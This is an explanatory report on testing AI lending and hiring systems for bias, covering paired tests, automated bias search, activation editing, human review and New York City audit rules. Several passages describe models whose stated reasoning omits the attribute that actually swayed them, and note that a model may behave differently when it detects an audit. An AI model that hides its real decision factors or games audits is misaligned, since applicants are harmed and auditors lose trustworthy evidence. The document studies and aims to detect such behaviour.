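A paired test can use the lender's own task. Economists developed it to study employers, by sending out job applications that differ only in a name that suggests a particular ethnic group. With a language model, the test works as follows:

1. Take real applications and remove any details that reveal the attribute.
2. Write two versions of each application that differ only in that attribute.
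3. Give both versions to the model in separate conversations, using the prompt that staff use.
4. Count the pairs in which the model approved only one version, and note which one.

Suppose the lender does this with 2,500 applications, and the versions mention either a minority religion or the majority one. These counts are illustrative:

| | Majority version approved | Majority version refused |
|---|---|---|
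| Minority version approved | 1,300 | 220 |
| Minority version refused | 128 | 852 |

The model approves 60.8% of the minority versions and 57.1% of the majority versions, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, those in which the two decisions differ. If religion had no effect, the model would favour each version about equally often. The test statistic is:

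χ² = (|220 − 128| − 1)² / (220 + 128) = 91² / 348 = 23.8

A model whose answers did not depend on religion would produce a value this large about once in a million tests. If the lender had instead compared two separate groups of 2,500 people, with the same approval rates as in the paired test, a gap this large would have arisen by chance about once in 125 tests. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both versions have the same income, debts and history. Random variation in the model's answers adds about equally to both counts, so it can make a small bias harder to detect but does not create the appearance of one.

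### Searching for biases nobody suspected

The tester still has to choose the attribute, and might never suspect something like the branch manager's note. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this choice, along with the rest of the test:

1. Group similar applications and select 30 varied ones. A language model reads them and suggests attributes that might affect a decision, without seeing any decisions.
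2. Have a second language model write paired versions for each attribute. A third checks the pairs, and the pipeline drops attributes whose edits also change something else.
3. Run the model under test on the original applications, and drop any attribute that its reasoning cites as a factor more than 30% of the time.
4. Run it on the paired versions, starting with about 200 applications and adding more in stages. Drop any attribute that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.
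5. Apply McNemar's test to the remaining attributes, with the Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes that entered testing.

Any attribute that survives testing is an unverbalised bias. The pipeline stops testing an attribute early if the evidence is already strong or is very unlikely to become strong, which cuts computation by about a third.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, using synthetic applications for the last two. They detected 52 unverbalised biases, some of which were different ways of testing the same attribute. The effects in hiring were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. Across all three tasks they ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 and averaged 3.4. The loan results included biases that a tester with a standard list of protected attributes would not have looked for:

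| Version with the higher approval rate | Models | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Formal instead of casual writing | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Fluent instead of faulty English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5, 4.8 and 2.1 |
| Female instead of male | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Minority instead of majority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
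| Minority instead of majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

The religion result comes from 2,500 applications. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decisions differed. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version but as outweighed by good credit in the other. In another pair, the model rated a janitor's reported income of $156,564 as implausible and flagged suspected fraud when the application described the janitor as Caucasian, but rated the same income as strong and approved the loan when the application described the janitor as African American.

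Whether a preference for formal writing is unfair is a separate question. A lender might think careful writing indicates a careful borrower, but formality could also be a proxy for education or first language.

To check the pipeline, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by adding instructions to its prompt. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to conceal, and correctly set aside all 40 it was told to state openly. Repeating the search is worthwhile because, in five runs on the same model and loan data, the pipeline found a gender bias every time but a bias linked to minority ethnicity only twice.

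### Limits of the automated search

The pipeline can find a bias only if the first language model proposes the attribute. If a branch manager's note appeared in a few of the lender's files but in none of the 30 selected ones, the pipeline would probably never test it. Loan officers can add attributes to the list, but this helps only with biases they already suspect.

Edits can also change more than intended. The quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes, but some flawed edits remain. In the published example for writing style, the applicant asks for money to take a nice vacation and relax in the casual version, but says the vacation will let their family recharge in the formal version. The model may have responded to the mention of family rather than the style.

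Keita and colleagues measured the effect of such differences. Their male and female résumés differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". When they varied the two sets of details separately on 300 résumés, the male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and assigned role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the researchers could detect an effect from name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap.

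The filter for cited attributes removes biases that the model mentions in its reasoning. In hiring, fluent English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, far more than any bias on the published list, but the pipeline left it out because 79% of the responses cited it. The filter also counts a statement that an attribute is irrelevant as citing it, so the pipeline could miss a model that calls ethnicity irrelevant but is still influenced by it. The lender should therefore look at every significant effect and treat the check on the reasoning as extra information.

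All 52 effects passed a strict significance test, but only 35 have confidence intervals that exclude zero. This is probably because the intervals use a formula for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Every unverbalised gender bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured minorities. Other studies report the opposite, partly because they tested older models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected only the candidate with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. It also favoured men. Every later model either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap.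 Most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and none significantly favoured men. Developers may have overcorrected when training newer models to avoid discrimination, but neither study tested this.

The age of the models does not fully explain the different results, because GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and still estimated higher salaries for men in the study by Keita and colleagues. The tasks also differed, since Gao, Jiang and Yan asked for a one-word decision on whether to interview a candidate, while Keita and colleagues asked for a salary. A model could reproduce the pay gap in its training data when estimating salaries and still prefer women when choosing whom to interview. The résumés differed too, as Gao, Jiang and Yan changed only the names.

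The prompt also affects the results. In Keita's separate test of names, titles and pronouns, three of four models gave the male version a higher estimate when told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when told to act as a senior expert. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's assessments of candidates reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements, and suggests that the direction of bias may depend on such wording.

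A test that compares only male and female names can miss the effect of having a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés without names as a control. One model gave a weak résumé lower ratings when it had a name, whether male or female, and another gave a strong résumé higher ratings when it had one.

The lender cannot tell from these studies which group language models favour in general, so it has to test the model version it uses on its own task, with its own prompt.

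### Realistic context

A small addition to a prompt can bring back a bias that an earlier test did not find. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used simple hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and gaps between groups were close to zero. The gaps returned when they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, even though the prompts still told the models not to discriminate.

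When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than otherwise identical White candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test.) Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. The researchers suspected the diversity language in Meta's text, but deleting it made little difference.

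Two common safeguards failed in these tests. Reading the reasoning did not reveal the bias, because Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or sex in 63 cases where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed its decision. Removing names did not prevent bias, because the models also favoured candidates with links to historically Black colleges.

The experiments still simplify real hiring, since most prompts had no detailed job description. But they show that a lender should test with the full prompt, including its lending policy and any instruction about how many applications to approve, and retest whenever someone edits the prompt.

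### Removing the bias inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's activations instead of its instructions. Their method finds a direction in the activations that separates two groups, and moves every activation to the midpoint between them:

1. Run the model on simple texts that differ in race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, rescale the result and call this direction u.
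3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, at every layer and token.

If one group's average along this direction is 6 and the other's is 2, the midpoint is 4. The edit lowers an activation of 5 to 4 and raises one of 2 to 4, so the candidates no longer differ along this direction. The researchers did the same for gender.

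In four models with public parameters, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when a college was the only indication of race, although the directions came from unrelated texts. This is good evidence that the models' decisions had depended on the information the edit removed. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

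A lender that uses a model through a commercial service usually cannot edit its activations. The method also needs a direction for each attribute, and the researchers tested only Black against White and male against female. It would not reduce a preference for formal writing unless someone had first discovered it.

### Probes for bias

An auditor with access to a model's activations can also train a probe on them to see whether they reveal a person's sex or ethnicity. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text about one group than to one about the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

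Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show that a probe's AUC depends heavily on the texts. They tested six models for gender, race, religion and age. When every text contained an explicit marker, such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases. When only 30% of the texts contained one, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 for the same models.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the drop. Suppose the probe recognises every marker and gives texts without one a middling score. If it compares two texts, one from each group:

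- Both have a marker 9% of the time, and the probe ranks them correctly.
- Exactly one has a marker 42% of the time, and the probe still ranks them correctly.
- Neither has a marker 49% of the time, and the probe is right half the time.

The best possible AUC is then 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. Hai and Li prove that, under their assumptions, no other kind of probe can do better.

If markers are rare and the sample is small, a probe's result will look like guessing even when the model represents the attribute clearly. For models like these, an ideal probe with 300 test texts has an even chance of detecting the attribute only if at least 5 or 6% of the texts carry a marker. Below that level, Hai and Li argue, an auditor should report that the test was too small, not that the model is unbiased. For a given number of test texts n, the requirement is approximately:

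n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / [3 × (AUC − 0.5)²]

AUC here is the highest value possible for the given share of marked texts. If 5% of the letters to the lender reveal the writer's ethnicity, that value is 0.549. A one-sided test with 5% significance and 80% power then needs about 870 letters, or more if the probe is less than ideal.

A positive result from a probe is also limited evidence of bias. A model needs to represent whether a text says "he" or "she" in order to write grammatical sentences, so a probe that detects this does not show that the model's decisions depend on it. To test something closer to behaviour, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a model would give a stereotyped answer. They studied five models on gender questions from BBQ and three other benchmarks. Asking the models to think step by step reduced bias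 in some cases and increased it in others, and most of the probes still predicted the answers well. Pearman and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting leaves the bias in place internally. The probes are weak support for this, because a model's activations usually indicate the answer it is about to give, whether or not that answer is biased.

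## Human review of automated decisions

Because tests can miss a bias and explanations can mislead, organisations often have a person check a model's decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim et al., 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. But reviewers also make mistakes, and human review can make decisions worse.

### Forms of review

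The lender could involve its loan officers in four ways. The times below assume that one officer works 1,600 hours a year and would spend a fifth of them on the job if it only involved approving the model's outputs.

| Form | What the officer sees | What the officer may do | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision with advice | The whole file and the model's score | Decide, giving the score any weight | 10 minutes for each of 10,000 |
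| Approval of each output | The proposed decision, perhaps with reasons | Accept or overrule | 2 minutes for each of 10,000 |
| Review of flagged cases | The whole file, for cases a rule picks out | Decide afresh | 1.5 hours for each of 1,000 |
| Appeals | The file and whatever the applicant adds | Uphold or reverse a refusal | 8 hours for each of 200 |

The first form easily turns into the second if officers are busy and read the score before the file. Review of flagged cases, as Amsterdam planned for its welfare model, depends on the rule that flags them. Appeals give the officer the most information, but they come after the refusal and only from people who know they can complain and have the means to.

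### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law specifically authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

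Token human review may not be enough to avoid Article 22. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank employee formally made each lending decision, but the court treated SCHUFA's score as an automated decision because the banks relied on it so heavily.

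Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems like the lender's. Its stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to detect errors, depart from its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, object that the Act has no provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole or on how long human oversight should last.

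Automation bias is also hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that showing a machine unduly swayed the reviewer requires knowing what the right decision was. In hiring, the supplier and the employer may not agree on what a fair decision is. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable evidence for now.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose the lender's model makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. Officers review all of them, correct 40% of the wrong ones and overturn 3% of the right ones:

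Errors that remain: 500 − (40% × 500) = 300

Errors that the officers add: 3% × 9,500 = 285

Total: 585

The officers left 97% of the right decisions alone and still added 85 errors overall, because there were 19 times as many right decisions to spoil as wrong ones to correct. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and o the share of right decisions that they overturn, review reduces errors only if:

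e × c > (1 − e) × o

At a correction rate of 40%, the officers would have to overturn fewer than 2.1% of the right decisions. In other words, more than half of the decisions they overturn must have been wrong. In the example, 200 of the 485 overturned decisions (41%) were wrong.

Review therefore becomes harder to justify as the model improves. If the model made 2,000 wrong decisions instead of 500, the same officers would reduce the errors to 1,440, but if it made only 200, they would increase them to 414.

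This count weights all errors equally. If the officers mostly correct rejections of reliable payers, and the errors they add are mostly approvals of small loans that go bad, the lender may accept 585 errors. The review is worthwhile if each error they correct would have done at least 1.43 times as much harm as each one they add.

### How people and models perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, provides broader evidence. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

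The outcome depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One team had used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
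| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the model. A loan officer who estimates the risk of default from the same records as the model is probably closer to the hotel-review case, but one who can call the applicant's employer may not be.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong, but it is reassuring that the results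 agree with the earlier analysis.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, in which 292 students predicted other people's scores in a maths test with advice from a statistical model or from other people. The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust advice that contained a large error than advice that contained a small one, and when they did adjust it, they made smaller changes. This is more troubling than the average loss of accuracy for an organisation that relies on reviewers to stop the worst mistakes.

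### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers invented the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias.

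For well-paid jobs, participants chose more White than non-White candidates in 49% of rounds without AI. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, based on the behaviour of real language models, participants matched it almost exactly (75% against 74%). In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

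The participants were online volunteers, and few had much hiring experience. The qualified candidates were also equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and accepting the AI's suggestion was a reasonable way to break a tie. The discrimination existed only across many choices. Similarly, a loan officer who reads one file at a time cannot see a gap in refusal rates between two groups.

Professionals did not filter out bias either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed in a real task. Some participants had no AI support, while others had either a "fair" model that ignored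 gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into a preference for men and also led to discrimination against Italians. Yet participants did not follow the advice closely. They chose an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as aversion to algorithms. Wilson's participants, by contrast, came close to copying their model's advice, but the model's bias reached the final decisions in both experiments.

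Reviewers can also add their own bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites studies of American courts in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

The best evidence that human review can reduce bias comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies for which recruiters could look at a list of AI recommendations before searching the database themselves. The AI's lists were less balanced by gender than those of recruiters working alone, but recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched produced the most balanced lists. The recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender, and they added candidates instead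 of only accepting or rejecting the AI's. They also chose when to consult the AI, partly by industry and difficulty, so the vacancies where they consulted it may have differed in other ways from those where they did not.

### Reviewers who cannot disagree in practice

Green examined 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, a restriction an agency can get around by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stress that staff have discretion. Only seven require "meaningful" human involvement, and none defines the word. Green concludes that most research contradicts these policies' assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. Exceptions include child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

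Staff can have the right to overrule an automated decision but find it hard to use in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories according to data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The system also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether they suited the person.

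Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims, had a similar problem. Staff were supposed to check debt notices, but their targets were based on the number issued, and many sent them without a proper review. Better training on automation bias would not have helped either group much, because their managers did not want them to disagree with the automated decisions.

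### Showing reviewers an explanation

Explanations are often used to counter automation bias, but the evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In their 2026 analysis, AI that gave explanations improved people's performance more than AI that did not, but this compared different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

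A convincing explanation can make a wrong recommendation more harmful. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Gaudeul's participants also received explanations, which used LIME to mark each of an applicant's characteristics with a plus or minus sign. The signs showed that being male counted in an applicant's favour, but participants still followed the advice.

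Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and participants had something to gain from being right. This is probably because such explanations make it easier to check an answer than to work it out afresh. If the lender's system cites a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and the payslips imply 30%, an officer can find the error in a minute. An officer told that income contributed 0.15 to the risk has nothing to compare with the file, and the figure may also misrepresent how the model would respond to a different income.

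Explanations are least useful for unusual cases. If a loan applicant has just returned from five years abroad, the model may count the missing credit history against them and produce a list of reasons that looks like any other. The loan officer has to notice that the list doesn't mention the time abroad.

### Making review more effective

The evidence for improvements is thinner than the evidence that review often fails. The EDPS recommends many measures but reports few measured effects.

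**The officer records a decision before seeing the model's.** Barot describes a study in which the quality of advice influenced doctors' diagnoses, whether the advice was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed a view. If so, the study supports this measure, but only indirectly. The measure takes as much time as deciding without a model, so the lender could reserve it for a sample of files.

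**Selective referral.** Suppose 250 of the model's 500 errors are among the 1,000 applicants closest to the threshold for refusal. If officers review only those applicants, at the same rates as before, they correct 100 errors and add about 23. Total errors fall from 500 to 423, and officers read only a tenth of the files. They don't see the errors that the model makes with confidence, so the lender should also review a random sample of the remaining files, although it will find those mistakes only after the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that dividing work between people and AI was associated with better results. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

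If the lender required two officers to agree independently before overturning a decision, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would correct 16% of the errors and overturn 0.09% of the right decisions. That would leave 429 errors. If either officer could overturn a decision alone, there would be 741 errors. In practice, officers tend to make mistakes on the same files, so the benefit of requiring agreement would be smaller.

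Organisations can test human reviewers by planting errors in the cases they review. Airport security systems do this by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images and showing screeners immediately whether they caught them. A lender could give its officers 200 files with planted errors, such as another applicant's income. If the officers caught 80, their correction rate for such errors would be 40%, give or take 7 percentage points. The lender would also need to include files without errors to measure how often officers overturn correct decisions. Planted cases work for errors with a known answer, but they cannot test whether an officer is right about who will repay.

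**Time and authority to disagree.** Barot reports that people follow algorithms more closely when they have very little time. An officer who must explain every overruled refusal that ends in default, but never a refusal that followed the model, is also safer agreeing with the model. Gaudeul's interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule and did not want to challenge their employer's policies. The lender could tell its officers to overrule the model when they know a relevant fact that it lacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes writing down the task, its risks and the system's degree of autonomy. In its hiring example, the stated risk is that the AI rates applicants below their actual suitability.

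**Tracking overrides.** The share of cases in which reviewers agree with the model is a poor measure of review quality by itself. An outside audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but perfect reviewers would also agree 95% of the time with a model that was right 95% of the time. The lender can learn more by comparing how often officers overrule refusals for different groups, and by tracking whether the applicants approved this way repay their loans. If the model refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 20%, and 30% of those approved by officers default, the officers are overruling the wrong refusals.

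Green would go further and require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting it. The agency could start only after the public had reviewed and approved its case. This has the advantage of testing human reviewers before anyone depends on them.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Some people want a human decision even if it is no more accurate. Corrêa and colleagues give two reasons besides correcting bias: a person can be held responsible, and a person can respond to someone's circumstances with empathy. In their example, a teacher asks why a student keeps failing, learns that the student has a learning disability and arranges a different kind of assessment, whereas a fixed rule would have recorded another fail.

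The lender's applicant who missed two payments during an illness might value the same chance to explain. The officer could still refuse the loan, but would have considered the applicant's account and could answer for the decision. Green doubts that review improves accuracy, but accepts that justice for individuals requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites research in which people found assessment by algorithm dehumanising.

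These reasons support some forms of review much more than others. An officer who spends two minutes approving a refusal gives the applicant no hearing and is in no position to take responsibility for the decision. An appeal to someone with time and authority gives the applicant a hearing and lets the reviewer take responsibility, even if it rarely changes the result. At eight hours each, 200 appeals would take almost as much staff time as deciding all 10,000 cases with the model's advice, but the time would go to people who had asked for a hearing. The lender would have to tell refused applicants that they can appeal, and make appealing easy.

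Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The EDPS uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when the whole system fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Green warns that oversight rules let agencies and suppliers shift blame onto junior staff. If an officer who has two minutes per file approves a discriminatory refusal, the people who chose the model and set that limit should be held responsible.

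## Audits by outsiders

The loan officers who check the model's decisions work for the people who chose the model, so an outside auditor is freer to criticise it. But the auditor can examine only what the lender or its supplier hands over.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | Whether the figures are complete and add up | Whether the underlying data are right |
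| Queries to the model | How the output changes when one input changes | How real applicants fared |
| Decision records | Refusal rates by group, and error rates where outcomes are known | Why the model produced a gap |
| Weights and training data | Which internal features affect the output, and which groups the data cover thinly | How staff use the output |
| Staff and internal documents | Why the lender chose its threshold, and which tests it ran but never published | Whatever nobody wrote down or will admit |

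An auditor can run paired tests using only queries. But a model can behave differently when it detects an audit, so the auditor cannot be sure from queries alone that real applicants get the same treatment. Decision records avoid this problem because they come from actual use. Even an auditor with access to all the model's weights would still need these records to find out how many women the lender refused last year.

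*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers consider a compromise in future laws for companies that want to protect their models' weights. The company would host the model and let the auditor run any test on it remotely, including tests of its separate parts, without handing over a copy.

### How New York City's audit law works

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring software and relies mainly on decision records. It covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The process has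 five steps:

1. The employer or the tool's supplier gives an independent auditor records of how the tool treated past applicants. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for either company or have a financial interest in it.
2. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the tool selected. The groups are based on sex, on race or ethnicity, and on combinations of the two.
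3. The auditor divides each rate by that of the group selected most often. The result is the impact ratio.
4. The employer publishes a summary on its website, with the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown.
5. The employer tells candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It must have a new audit every year to keep using the tool.

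Suppose the lender's New York office screens job applicants with such a tool, and it selects 60% of men and 45% of women. The impact ratio for women is 45/60 = 0.75. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

The ratio does not depend on how many people applied. If the tool selected 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would be 0.75, but that would be weak evidence of bias. If the office had picked 21 of those 40 people by lottery, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher would have been 0.75 or less in 53% of draws. If the tool selected 1,200 of 2,000 men and 900 of 2,000 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would almost never produce a ratio that low. An auditor could calculate in advance how many applicants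 a reliable comparison needs, but *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official answers to common questions, states that the city sets no standard for statistical significance.

### What the required figures leave out

The law sets no pass mark and, according to the same official answers, requires no specific action whatever the results are. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, including the city's own, which a different city agency enforces.

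Auditors do not have to examine age, disability or pregnancy. They also do not have to check accuracy, since none of the required calculations uses data on job performance. A tool that selected applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 if enough people applied.

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. In one of the rule's examples, which covers 2,571 applicants, Native American women are the only group combining race and sex with a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women, giving a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor could omit that ratio, which is reasonable with so few people.

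But a group's share of the applicants is a poor guide to whether it is large enough to test. In the rule's other example, which has 168 applicants, two groups of four people each exceed 2%, so the auditor must include them. In an audit of 200,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 3,900.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own thresholds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is then 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of the shares interviewed is 5%/15% = 0.33.

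Readers may also learn little about an employer from the audit it publishes. Employers can share one audit based on pooled records, even if they were not hiring for similar jobs, as long as each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If records are too scarce, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. But auditors are not allowed to estimate applicants' race or sex from other information, such as names. This rule prevents the distortions caused by such estimates, but it leaves out everyone who did not state their race or sex.

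### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits and above 1 in 54%. A ratio above 1 is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires.

Some audits used test data with no evident connection to real applicants. One used scores from a random-number function, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. Several employers that used the same supplier's tools posted partly identical results and did not make clear whether they had pooled their data.

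The most serious weakness was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the others. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range of selection rates that each group could have had:

Lowest rate = selected / (known members + unknown applicants)

Highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) / (known members + unknown applicants)

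Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45/150 = 30% and the ratio 0.60. If it selected them all, the rate would be 95/150 = 63% and the ratio 1.27.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest of the applicants, the share fell to 28%.

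Some companies still made broad claims. One supplier wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any biases, but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools "pass" verdicts even though most applicants' data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

### How many employers comply

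For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

These low numbers do not show how many employers break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law does not cover an employer that gives the tool's score no more weight than a recruiter's opinion. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. An employer could also use token human review to claim that its tool is out of scope.

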